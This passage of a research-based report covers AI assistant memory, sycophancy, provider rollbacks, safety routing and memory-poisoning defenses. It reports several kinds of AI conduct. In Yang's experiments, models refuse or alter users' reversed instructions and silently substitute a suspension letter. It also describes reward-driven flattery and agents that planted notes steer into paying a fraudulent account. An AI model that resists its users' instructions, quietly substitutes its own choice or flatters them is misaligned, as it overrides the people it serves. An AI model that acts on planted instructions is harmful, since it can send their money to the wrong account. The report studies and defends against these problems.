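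These rates are much higher than users should expect in everyday conversations, because the researchers searched for cases that cause failures. One bad answer in three attempts was also enough to fail a case. If every case is equally difficult and a single answer fails with probability $r$, the chance of at least one failure in three is

$$1 - (1-r)^3.$$

For the median leakage rate of 53 percent, this gives $r \approx 22$ percent. The true average for single answers is higher if some cases are harder than others, but it can't exceed 53 percent. By the same calculation, the median model's sycophancy rate for a single answer is between 72 and 98 percent, which is very high even for difficult cases. The newest models tested date from late 2025, so current ones may do better.

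### When shared history overrides an instruction

An assistant can also keep acting on a decision the user has since reversed. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, October 2026) reports experiments on this problem, which Yang calls "relational schema lock-in". It makes it harder for users to change direction, whereas product lock-in makes it harder to leave.

In one experiment, six models each discussed a simulated executive's decision to remove an employee called Alex with that executive for ten rounds. In some runs, the executive defended the decision and then asked for an email offering Alex the job back. In others, the executive came to regret it but asked for an announcement ruling out Alex's return. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the requested text in 4 of 45 runs and usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider first. Kimi K2.6 wrote it in 26 runs, GLM-5 in 34, DeepSeek V4-Pro and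 Gemini 3.1 Pro in 44, and GPT-5.5 in all 45.

The discussion had caused the resistance. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests in a new conversation, they wrote all 130 texts. A user who meets this kind of resistance could therefore start a new conversation, but would have to supply any useful context again.

A model can also write the text without fully following the instruction. Of the 197 emails and announcements, 71 contained changes nobody had asked for, such as an added apology. In a second scenario, a founder talked with the models about taking the company public, then decided to keep it private and asked for an email to the board. Of the 90 responses, only 9 carried out that decision, while 45 withheld the email and 36 announced a pause or delay instead.

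Yang then tested how people react to such interventions. In an online experiment, 360 Americans managed an imaginary investment and used an AI assistant to write a letter supporting it. After another investor pulled out, the participants chose to withdraw and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. Yang had scripted the assistant's replies and varied them at random.

| What the assistant did | Sent a letter | Sent a cancellation |
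|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88% | 88% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the person's earlier reasons | 47% | 47% |
| Questioned the decision without citing them | 55% | 55% |
| Asked whether the person wanted its opinion | 61% | 61% |
| Openly resisted, citing the shared history | 60% | 60% |
| Wrote a letter suspending the investment instead | 87% | 12% |

The assistant's open objections stopped many people from sending a letter, but everyone who sent one sent the letter they had asked for. A substituted suspension letter was harder to notice. People given that letter were no more likely to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision than people whose assistant had obeyed. Three-quarters of those given the suspension letter sent it, including 11 who said afterwards that they wanted to cancel.

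Citing the person's earlier reasons made no detectable difference, so the results don't show that history makes an objection more persuasive. Many people were also undecided. Even when the assistant obeyed, 43 percent later said they would rather suspend the investment than cancel it. Yang's models drew on one long conversation rather than saved memory, and Yang describes extending the results to saved memory as plausible but untested.

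Users also don't always want an assistant to follow their latest instruction. Yang also collected public reports of assistants that resisted requests. In one, a programmer who wanted to learn had asked an assistant not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete piece of code, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. Turning memory off would protect users from unwanted resistance, but it would also remove rules like this one.

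### Can finer controls replace all-or-nothing memory?

*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) tested a way to reduce leakage without deleting anything. Products often give a model its notes as one long list. The researchers had another model sort the notes under headings such as health, finance and employment, then ran seven models on *PersistBench*. They compared this with a stricter method that left out any note whose wording differed too much from the question. The table gives average failure rates. The leakage figures for the two sorted versions were calculated from the reported reductions.

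| How the model received the notes | Leakage failures | Useful-memory failures |
|---|---|---|
| One unsorted list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| Sorted under 11 fixed headings | 50.5% | 24.4% |
| Sorted, with new headings where needed | 47.4% | 20.7% |
| Only notes similar to the question | 24.4% | 71.3% |

Adding headings where needed, such as "family", lowered leakage for all seven models and helped them use relevant notes. But the improvement was modest, and models still failed nearly half of the leakage cases. Leaving out notes reduced leakage much further but made models miss useful information in most of the cases that needed it. Each case had at most 16 notes, and sorting may be harder in a memory with hundreds.

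Pulipaka and colleagues found that having a separate model choose which notes to pass on was a better compromise than filtering them by similarity. It cut leakage failures from 50 to 31 percent but raised useful-memory failures from 19 to 27 percent. Filtering by similarity at the strictest threshold eliminated leakage, but models then failed 97 percent of the cases that needed memory, which is little better than turning memory off.

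Sorting or choosing notes barely reduced sycophancy, which fell only from 96.5 percent to about 95 percent in Hannoon and colleagues' tests. This is probably because a stored opinion often concerns the same subject as the question. The translator's view of machine translation, for example, would appear under "employment", where the model would search when she asks about her work.

Not saving opinions might work better. By default, Claude doesn't store information about health, religion, politics, gender identity and similar subjects. This would probably keep out many of the notes behind the ideological, identity and health cases in *PersistBench*, which make up 88 of its 200 sycophancy cases. But another 81 involve professional beliefs, and Claude's memory is designed to save professional context. A developer can also instruct the model not to treat the user's opinions as facts. The best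 instructions Pulipaka and colleagues tried included this warning. Those instructions reduced both kinds of harm, with less loss of useful memory than telling the model to ignore notes by default.

Finer controls therefore help users avoid choosing between full memory and none when they worry that information will turn up in the wrong place. The translator can already keep each client in a separate project, which is stricter than adding headings because it blocks outside notes altogether. She has no comparable setting that lets an assistant remember her opinions but stops it from flattering them, so a chat without memory is still safer when she wants a frank answer.

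### How many people use these controls?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages explain their memory controls in detail but don't give the number of people who inspect, edit or turn off memory. Companies can't easily count this for their own staff either. On Claude's Enterprise plan, for example, the audit log records when an owner turns memory on or off for the organization, but not when an employee edits an entry.

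The experiments can't show whether long-term users restrict their assistants less. Pulipaka et al. and Hannoon et al. tested models rather than users, and Yang's participants had no memory settings to choose. None of these studies examined how the value of someone's stored state relates to the limits that person sets.

Claude's memory menu would allow a simple test of whether people are reluctant to delete memories they value. A user who turns memory off must choose between pausing it and permanently deleting every entry. If people are reluctant, those with larger and older memories should choose to pause more often. Experienced users also understand the two options better, so Anthropic would have to account for that, perhaps by explaining the difference to everyone first.

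Defaults will also affect counts of how many people use memory. In most organizations created on or after October 31, 2026, Claude's memory is on by default for each member, while in older ones it stays off until the member turns it on. If far more members have memory on in the newer organizations a few months later, many of them will probably have kept the default rather than weighed what their notes are worth.

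## What happens when a provider reverses an update or tightens safety?

Providers also restrict AI systems, often without warning. They may withdraw a model that behaves badly or add a safety measure to one people already use. Either change can disrupt what users have built up with an assistant, even if all their saved notes remain.

### What a rollback leaves behind

ChatGPT's models run on servers that OpenAI controls, so the company can keep an earlier version available after releasing a new one. To roll back, it sends users' requests to the earlier version again. Chats and memories are stored with the user's account rather than with a version of the model, so a rollback leaves them in place.

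In the notation used earlier, an update changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, and a rollback changes them back. If the withdrawn model added notes $\Delta$ to the memory $M$ in the meantime, the full sequence is

$$(M, \theta) \to (M, \theta') \to (M \cup \Delta, \theta') \to (M \cup \Delta, \theta).$$

After a provider reverses an update, the restored model reads notes that the withdrawn one wrote. Those notes may differ from the ones the restored model would have written, because an update can change what a model saves. OpenAI announced on April 25, 2025 that an update to GPT-4o would change when the model saved memories. The company withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered people.

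Suppose the translator told ChatGPT that weekend that she was thinking of leaving the agency, her steadiest source of work. The model praised her courage and saved the note "User is leaving the agency to translate novels." After the rollback, a more balanced model would be given this note as fact. It might advise her on approaching publishers when it should first have asked whether she could afford to leave.

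Old chats can have the same effect. If she continued that conversation after the rollback, the restored model would read the flattering replies along with her own messages. Later models might read them too. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models.

Few notes would usually be affected. If the assistant saves three notes a week, it would add about two in five days. Deleting those would set the translator back very little, while wiping the whole memory would set her back 12 hours. But she would have to know which notes to check. A provider that records when it saved each note could mark the ones from those days for her to review. Restoring the memory to an earlier date would also remove the affected notes, but it would delete anything useful saved since. Neither of OpenAI's two posts about the episode mentions checking what the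 withdrawn version had stored.

### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day, according to its post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had decided this behavior was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

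The update combined several changes, including changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent information. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score that the model is trained to increase. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

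This can happen in a simplified case where a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 70 percent and ratings 30 percent, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.71 to 0.69. At 60 and 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, so training favors flattery even though nobody chose it as a goal.

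OpenAI's tests did not catch the update's sycophancy. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt "slightly off", but the company had not asked them to look for sycophancy and had no release test that measured it. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped train the model, so it was poorly suited to detecting that the model was too eager to please.

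OpenAI also said that users' memories had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. *PersistBench* later found that stored opinions made many models more sycophantic in test cases designed to be difficult. Neither source shows how much memory contributed to the sycophancy in April 2025. If it did contribute, restoring the old weights would have removed only part of the cause for users whose memories contained strong opinions.

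### What OpenAI has changed since

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials looked good. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, would give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and might let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to announce even subtle changes and explain their known limitations.

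In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it. The company had meant to improve the length of the model's answers, but its automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags, so this time it did not have to rely on users to notice the fault.

OpenAI's record on announcing changes is mixed. In August 2024, it described an update to GPT-4o as "Bug fixes and performance improvements" and said it could not yet describe in detail how the answers differed. By May 2025, it was announcing changes as small as a revised instruction about generating images. But on January 10, 2026, it accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 reasoned at its "Extended" setting, and it did not disclose the mistake until it restored the setting 25 days later, on February 4, in that day's release note. Someone who noticed worse answers in January could easily have blamed their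 own prompts.

In September 2026, OpenAI also canceled a next-generation model planned for October, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). No customers had built habits or work around the model, so they lost nothing when OpenAI canceled it.

### Microsoft's limits on Bing chats

On February 17, 2023, Microsoft limited its Bing chatbot to five turns per conversation and 50 turns per person a day, soon after opening it to early testers that month. A turn is one question and its answer. Journalists and researchers had got the chatbot to become "emotional", reveal internal information or get confused, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023).

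Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* said that Bing limited the length of conversations because very long ones could confuse the model. At the limit, users had to start a new conversation, and Bing cleared the previous context. Microsoft said the vast majority of people found their answers within five turns and only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. Losing context therefore mainly affected the minority who used Bing for longer tasks.

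These users objected, and within a week Microsoft began raising the limits. The last column of the table shows how often someone with 20 related questions would have had to start again and re-explain the task.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day | Restarts in a 20-question task |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 17 | 5 | 50 | 3 |
| By February 22 | 6 | 60 | 3 |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 | 1 |
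| March 13 | 15 | 150 | 1 |
| Late March | 20 | 200 | 0 |

The dates and figures come from Microsoft's follow-up post, *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, and from Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023), OnMSFT (2023) and Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023). Microsoft also raised the daily limit to 100 on February 24.

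In the follow-up post, Microsoft acknowledged that many people wanted longer chats and said it was looking for a responsible way to restore them. It also planned to let users choose a more precise or more creative tone. When Microsoft raised the limits on March 8, its executive Yusuf Mehdi said engineers' progress on quality had made the company confident enough to do so.

Microsoft had found that Bing could become repetitive or unhelpful in conversations of 15 or more questions, Search Engine Journal reported. By the end of March, Microsoft allowed 20 questions. It may have fixed enough of the problem to make this safe, or it may have accepted more risk to satisfy its users. The published figures don't show which, because they don't include how often long conversations went wrong before and after each increase. Microsoft introduced the strict limit within a day of announcing it and loosened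 it gradually, which protected users while engineers worked on the fault.

### Safety routing in ChatGPT

OpenAI's safety routing interrupted conversations differently, by changing which model answered. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. It would do this "regardless of which model a person first selected", because its tests showed that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently.

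By late September, people who had chosen GPT-4o were noticing answers from another model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI had started testing the system, which could switch models for a single message. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Turley described the triggers as "sensitive and emotional topics". The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that this was broader than the acute distress mentioned in the first announcement.

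Each switch is like a very short update in which another model answers one message and the user's chosen model can answer the next. OpenAI's descriptions don't suggest that the user loses any notes or chats. But for someone who relies on a model's tone, a sudden change in the middle of an emotional conversation may be worse than one between conversations.

Subscribers complained that they could not turn off OpenAI's safety routing system or easily tell when it had acted. In TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, one accused the company of "silent overrides". BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* reports that others and many experts welcomed the protection, but that some people complained it treated adults like children. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* paraphrases a complaint from later that autumn that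 new safety updates were blocking conversations the user had "had safely for months".

Even an accurate detector can cause many unwanted switches if few messages come from people in distress. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 messages do, and the detector catches 95 of them but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It then switches models for 95 messages that need extra care and 495 that don't, so about one switch in six is justified. OpenAI has not published its detector's actual error rates. The translator might trigger a needless switch by asking for help with a hospital scene in a novel. A needless switch does far less harm than a missed crisis, but people who see mostly needless switches will think the system is badly designed, even if it protects others.

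Wu's collection of #keep4o posts suggests that stored state had little to do with these objections. About 21 percent of the posts that made demands opposed changes to the model's behavior, a category that includes routing and other safety and configuration changes. Of those posts, 39 percent complained that the alternatives were inadequate and 30 percent defended GPT-4o's style or quality. Only 2 percent mentioned personalized support or shared history.

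OpenAI changed the system on October 3, 2025, when it updated GPT-5 Instant, its faster model, to handle distress better and began routing sensitive messages to it unless the user had chosen a reasoning model. The company said this would give people helpful answers faster. In December it removed the router for people on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan, Go. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said these users preferred the standard chat experience and that its newer GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety tests.

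The December change removed the router for free users, who could not choose GPT-4o at all. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept the router. They included many of the people who had chosen GPT-4o and complained about being switched away from it, so the change was not a clear victory for the protesters. It may also have reduced free users' protection only slightly, since OpenAI had already been sending many distressed users to an Instant model.

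### Does protest delay safety changes?

On one reading of these episodes, users' attachment slows providers' safety changes. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of psychological safety in successive GPT models, cites a researcher's warning that a model built to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety problem in itself. GPT-4o is the best example, because protest delayed its retirement even though OpenAI considered its replacement safer. Wu notes that during the delay, a member of OpenAI's technical staff publicly called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would "die soon".

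OpenAI brought GPT-4o back even though the protest had not reduced ChatGPT's overall use. In an August 2025 interview with The Verge, copied in TechYes' *Chatgpt 4o gpt 5 model backlash replacement*, Turley said usage had gone up since GPT-5's release.

On the other reading, complaints show that abrupt changes do real harm, and they lead to better notice and more choice. In the same interview, Turley promised that OpenAI would warn users before retiring GPT-4o, as it already did for developers and business customers. It later warned them, but only shortly beforehand.

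The two readings are compatible, because notice can make a provider more willing to act. Suppose a safety change would prevent $1 million of harm a month, of which the provider bears $200,000. If making the change abruptly would cost the provider $300,000 a month in canceled subscriptions, it has a financial reason to wait. If a month's notice reduced that loss to $100,000, the provider would go ahead. The notice period would still allow $1 million of harm, but a six-month delay would allow $6 million. A month is too long to wait when a fault is severe, which is why OpenAI's retirement policy for developers allows faster action on safety grounds.

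A case from February 2026 supports the second reading more clearly. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers, with extra safeguards against cyberattacks. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but could not rule it out. When its monitors detected suspicious activity, OpenAI sent the user's requests to a less capable model. On February 12, a paying customer complained in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on a programmers' forum, that the service had "silently" switched to GPT-5.2. The customer had noticed only because the answers became slower and felt different. A bug had also caused the monitors to flag some people wrongly.

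OpenAI kept the safeguard and planned to tell people when it had switched their model. It also let legitimate security workers verify their identity to regain access, according to company statements quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on its developer forum. The complaints showed that users weren't getting adequate notice, which OpenAI could fix without removing the safeguard. But these customers wanted a capable programming tool, so the case is weak evidence of how a provider would treat people attached to a companion.

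GPT-4o's final retirement that same month is a better test of attachment. Earlier protest had delayed it, but OpenAI gave users time to adapt and then went ahead despite heavier protest than in August 2025.

OpenAI sometimes makes models less cautious even when users aren't campaigning over their attachment to a model. In March 2026 it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to produce fewer unnecessary caveats and refusals, and said this reflected user feedback. Users' annoyance may therefore influence safety behavior as much as the fear of losing a familiar companion does. Whether the update made the model less safe depends on whether the caveats it removed were useful, which OpenAI's announcement doesn't establish.

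People also protest when safety isn't involved. In November 2026, OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6, and fans called the change "painful" and its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). A provider can't tell from the strength of such a reaction whether it removed something dangerous or something good.

The speed of OpenAI's own corrections only loosely fits the first reading. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within five days of starting to release it, and the faulty o4-mini in less than a week, before many people could have grown used to either. It took six months to remove GPT-4o, which people had used for more than a year. But the flattering version had an obvious fault and a ready replacement, whereas GPT-4o's risks were harder to measure and many people found the model useful. A fairer comparison would need two equally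 serious faults, one in a new model and one in a model that people had used for a year.

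## When is it safer to wipe an assistant's memory, and what does wiping cost?

When someone breaks into an ordinary computer program, its owner usually fixes the flaw, changes the passwords and restarts the program. Singh and Singhal (2026) point out that these steps do not remove malicious content from an AI agent's stored memory. A patch changes the software or the weights $\theta$, and a restart clears the current prompt, but neither changes the notes $M$, so the restarted agent retrieves the same malicious note and acts on it.

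Memory poisoning can also cause damage long after the attack. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that asks its agent on May 30 to review a supplier's paperwork. An attacker has added payment instructions that apply only until June 30. The agent saves the instructions without the end date, and on July 13 it pays an invoice into an obsolete account. Someone who checked only the July conversation would see an ordinary invoice, because the agent saved the instructions in May.

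By then the agent may also have copied the error, because assistants write summaries from notes and profiles from summaries. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, warn that a poisoned note can seem more authoritative once the software condenses it into a general lesson. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a 2026 conference paper, found that agents designed to save and retrieve more aggressively were easier to exploit. The saving and retrieval that make a memory worth keeping therefore also expose it to attack.

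### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Most research on memory poisoning uses simulated attacks, but companies have tried a mild form of poisoning on real users. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported finding 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies in links from 60 days of email traffic. The companies had hidden instructions behind buttons labeled "Summarize with AI". Someone who clicked one got a summary, but the button also told their assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 were legitimate businesses, including health and finance companies and one that sold security products.

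Microsoft counted attempts to plant memories, so its report shows that ordinary businesses will try this, but not how many people's assistants they have changed. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier problems in its own Copilot.

Microsoft advises users to delete any memories they don't remember creating, and to consider a reset if they have clicked a suspicious link. The first piece of advice is hard to apply because most legitimate notes would look unfamiliar too. Assistants write most of their notes without being asked, as the study reported by CJR found for ChatGPT.

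A reset can also cost more than this kind of poisoning does. Suppose a planted note leads the translator to spend $200 on software she would not otherwise have chosen. Wiping the assistant's memory would cost her $600, so she would be better off leaving the note in place than wiping everything. Finding and deleting only that note would be worthwhile if it took her less than four hours.

### Four ways to respond

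False bank details are more dangerous. Suppose the translator's inbox agent saved some on November 3, and she becomes suspicious on November 20. By then the agent has used them to write a weekly summary and update a client's profile.

A full wipe is the simplest response. She deletes every entry, along with any old chats the product could use to rebuild them. She doesn't need to know which note is false or when it arrived, and it doesn't matter that the agent copied it. But she loses the full 12 hours.

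She could instead restore a backup from before November 3. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes software that allows this by saving a new version of the memory whenever the agent writes to it. The software stores a log of changes, the details and contents of each version, and a marker for the active version. To go back, the user picks a version or describes it in ordinary words, and the software moves the marker to it. The agent can then read only what its memory contained at that point.

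This removes the false note and both copies, but also 17 days of good notes. If the backup keeps 95 percent of her memory's value, she loses 36 minutes, or $30. By the earlier calculation, with $10,000 at stake, restoring the backup would be worthwhile even if the chance of corruption were only 0.3 percent. But she has to know roughly when the false note arrived, because a backup from November 10 would contain it.

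An old backup can also bring back things she has deleted since, such as a former client's confidential details. Lin and colleagues therefore propose that a rollback from time $t$ to an earlier time $t_0$ should satisfy

$$L(\text{rollback}(M_t, t_0)) = P_t(L(M_{t_0})),$$

where $L$ is the part of the memory in active use and $P_t$ removes anything that later deletions or access rules exclude.

She loses less by deleting only selected entries, if she can find them. She needs a readable list and some way to recognize the false note, such as a record of the email it came from. But if she deletes only that note, the summary and the profile still contain the wrong account number.

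In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) show how common such copies can be. They planted 71 secrets in long conversations and had a language model write memories from those conversations. After they made the original messages permanently unreadable, someone with access to the remaining files could still recover 67 of the secrets. A false account number could spread in the same way.

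The most selective response is to trace everything derived from the false note and rebuild it. The software follows recorded links from the note to the summary and the profile, removes all three, and rewrites the summary and profile from the remaining sources. This works only if every entry lists the messages, files and notes it came from, and those sources still exist.

| Response | Records it requires | What the translator loses | How it can fail |
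|---|---|---|---|
| Full wipe | None | All her notes | The product rebuilds the false note from another source |
| Dated backup | Copies of earlier versions and an estimate of when the false note arrived | Everything saved since the backup | The backup already contains the false note |
| Deleting chosen entries | A readable list, preferably with sources | Only what she deletes | She misses the note or its copies |
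| Tracing and rebuilding | The sources of every entry, and a log of how the agent wrote it | Anything the software can't rebuild | The log is incomplete |

### How well does tracing work?

In *Selective Revocation and Replay*, Uyar compared these responses in eight simulated series of tasks. In each series, an agent read a malicious file and then did ordinary work. After the repair, Uyar tested whether the attack still worked and whether the agent could use a harmless fact it had learned earlier. The table gives results for agents that stored separate notes.

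| Response | Attack still worked | Useful facts retained | Model calls after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 8 |
| Full reset | 0% | 0% | 8 |
| Deleting the source | 0% | 0% | 8 |
| Returning to a checkpoint and repeating later work | 0% | 75% | 17 |
| Tracing and rebuilding | 0% | 75% | 9 |

Tracing kept as many useful facts as returning to a checkpoint, and needed only one more model call than doing nothing. The reset scored zero on the test of useful facts, but the agent also failed that test when nobody repaired it, so the zero overstates the loss caused by the reset.

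When the agent kept one running summary instead of separate notes, the software could not safely rebuild only the affected part, so it returned to the checkpoint every time and needed 17 calls. An assistant that stores short, separate notes is therefore easier to repair.

Uyar then tried tracing on two of the task series with a real language model, and it worked in all six runs. In one series, the malicious file contained an instruction to answer questions about expenses from a restricted document. The software removed four entries and repeated two writing steps. The agent then used the public policy again and still remembered a harmless fact about contractors' expenses. But Uyar had told the software which file was malicious, and the translator doesn't know whether she has a false note.

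*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also starts from known bad memories, but its method tries to remove less. The method can keep something derived from a bad memory if it also has independent support. For example, it may keep the client's profile if the profile cites both the false note and a genuine contract.

In 150 test cases, this tracing method corrected the agent's answer 85.3 percent of the time and preserved every good memory. The best alternative, in which a language model judged what to repair, corrected 77.3 percent. But the fault returned more often after tracing, 26.6 percent of the time compared with 12.1 percent. Those rates match 34 of the 128 cases that tracing corrected and 14 of the 116 that the alternative corrected. If Wang and colleagues calculated the rates this way, tracing fixed 94 cases without the fault returning, and the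 alternative fixed 102.

Some of the recurrences may happen because the method keeps a whole plan if even one of its sources is unaffected, including when that source supports only part of the plan. A client's profile could therefore be kept because the contract was unaffected, and still contain the false account number.

Ameur and colleagues take the opposite approach and treat a memory as derived from every message the model could see when it wrote that memory. This catches every copy inside the system but also removes many notes that the message never influenced. If a memory draws on $f$ messages and the user asks the system to forget a random fraction $p$ of all messages, the memory survives with a probability of about

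$$(1-p)^f.$$

If the user deletes 1 percent of messages, a memory written from 4 messages has a 4 percent chance of being erased, and one written from 130 has a 73 percent chance. The experiments closely matched this, with 3.8 percent of derived memories erased when the model wrote from 4 messages at a time and 73.0 percent when it summarized whole sessions.

Lin and colleagues report that under cautious tracing, the agent's question-answering score fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with session summaries, but only from 31.8 to 30.7 with the shorter extracts. If an assistant writes long summaries, cautious tracing can therefore reduce its performance almost as much as a wipe. The model can use the surviving messages to rewrite what it lost, which takes one call for each affected session or extract.

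### Why removing the poison often damages the rest

Agents did worse when they had to find the bad memory themselves. *MemSecBench* tested 310 cases on 24 combinations of two agent programs, four memory systems and three language models. In each case, the agent encountered malicious content during ordinary work. The content stayed in memory 84.2 percent of the time, and in 50.3 percent of all cases it later led to a harmful action.

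The researchers also asked a separate copy of each poisoned agent to clean up its memory, without saying what was wrong. The agents removed the malicious content in 86.3 percent of poisoned cases, but they also kept all the required good memories in only 56.1 percent. The table shows all four outcomes, and the last is the remainder after subtracting the other three.

| | Kept all required good memories | Lost at least one |
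|---|---|---|
| Removed the malicious content | 56.1% | 30.2% |
| Did not remove it | 6.4% | 7.3% |

In the 30.2 percent of cases that make up the gap, the agent ended the threat but also lost something useful. The standard is strict, because losing one required memory counts the same as losing them all. If the translator had 40 equally useful notes, she would lose 18 minutes if one were wiped and 12 hours if all of them were.

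Results varied widely between configurations. The best combined an agent program called OpenClaw, a memory system called A-MEM and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it succeeded on both counts in 93 percent of poisoned cases. Replacing OpenClaw with another agent program, Hermes, lowered the rate to 24 percent. Each configuration ran each case only once, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large. A user can't tell from the model alone whether an agent will clean its memory safely, so it makes sense to save a copy of the memory first and compare the two versions afterwards.

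### A score that gives a wipe zero

Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, reports results from PurgeBench, a test that plants 30 bad entries in a memory store and scores attempts to clean it. The score combines eradication $E$ (how much of the poison the repair removes), retained utility $U$ (how much useful memory it keeps) and resistance to re-emergence $R$ (how well it stops the poison from coming back). Each runs from 0 to 1. The score is the harmonic mean of the first two, multiplied by the third:

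$$\text{score} = \frac{2EU}{E+U} \times R.$$

A repair with $E = 0.9$, $U = 0.6$ and $R = 0.95$ has a harmonic mean of $E$ and $U$ of $1.08/1.5 = 0.72$, and multiplying by $R$ gives a score of 0.68. A full wipe scores zero because it removes all the poison but keeps nothing useful ($U = 0$). Doing nothing also scores zero, because it keeps everything useful but removes no poison ($E = 0$). An ordinary average would give both options 0.5 before the multiplication by $R$.

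The best of seven procedures scored 0.64 by deleting every entry from an untrusted source, which is possible only if the memory system records sources. A set of detectors that look for suspicious text scored 0.036 because the planted facts sounded plausible.

No automatic procedure could remove a malicious instruction embedded in a genuine note without destroying the note. For example, the translator's agent might store a client's spelling preference and a false account number in the same sentence. Munirathinam's tool sets such notes aside for a person to review. Munirathinam built both the tool and the benchmark, so the results need independent testing.

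Giving a wipe a score of zero makes sense for comparing repair tools, because otherwise a tool could score well by deleting everything. But the score doesn't depend on how much harm the poison could do, so a user can't use it to decide whether to wipe. Suppose the translator knows that her memory contains a harmful note. A repair has a 90 percent chance of removing it and keeps 60 percent of her memory's value. The table compares her expected costs, assuming that a wipe always works and that nothing harmful comes back afterward.

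| Harm if the note stays | Do nothing | Repair | Full wipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $200 | $260 | $600 |
| $1,000 | $1,000 | $340 | $600 |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | $1,240 | $600 |

The repair costs her $240 in lost notes plus a tenth of the possible harm. A wipe is the better choice once the harm exceeds $3,600, although it would still score zero on PurgeBench. A better tool would raise that threshold to $57,000 if its repairs kept 95 percent of the value and failed only 1 percent of the time.

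### Reducing a memory's influence without deleting it

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a repair method called DREAM, which keeps every memory but gives each one a weight between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies this weight by how closely the memory matches the current question, so it rarely retrieves a memory with a very low weight.

To find suspicious memories, DREAM adds a little random noise to the list of numbers that represents each one and measures how well the memory withstands the change. Poisoned memories tend to be less stable. DREAM flags those that score well below average, and reduces their weight over repeated cycles:

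$$w_{t+1} = w_t e^{-\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \lambda_0(1 + ks)(1 - c).$$

Here $s$ is how suspicious the memory looks, $c$ is how useful it has proved, and $\lambda_0$ and $k$ are settings. The best settings in the researchers' hospital-records test were $\lambda_0 = 0.4$ and $k = 10$, which would cut the weight of a memory with $s = 0.5$ and $c = 0$ from 1 to 0.09 in one cycle. If that memory matched a question with a similarity of 0.9, its score would drop from 0.9 to 0.08, and a genuine memory with a similarity of 0.5 would rank above it.

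The table shows some of the results with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. Accuracy refers to ordinary questions.

| Attack and task | Attack success, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Memories with a hidden trigger, hospital records | 100% → 2% | 71% → 85% |
| Memories with a hidden trigger, general questions | 60% → 0% | 26% → 61% |
| Memories planted through normal-looking requests, hospital records | 91% → 2% | 70% → 77% |
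| Memories planted through normal-looking requests, general questions | 91% → 12% | 29% → 58% |

In the last test, a language model that audited the agent's memory was safer than DREAM. It stopped every attack, but its accuracy was lower, at 52.5 percent. In a timing test, DREAM took 178 seconds to answer ten questions, while the four other defenses took 214 to 433 seconds.

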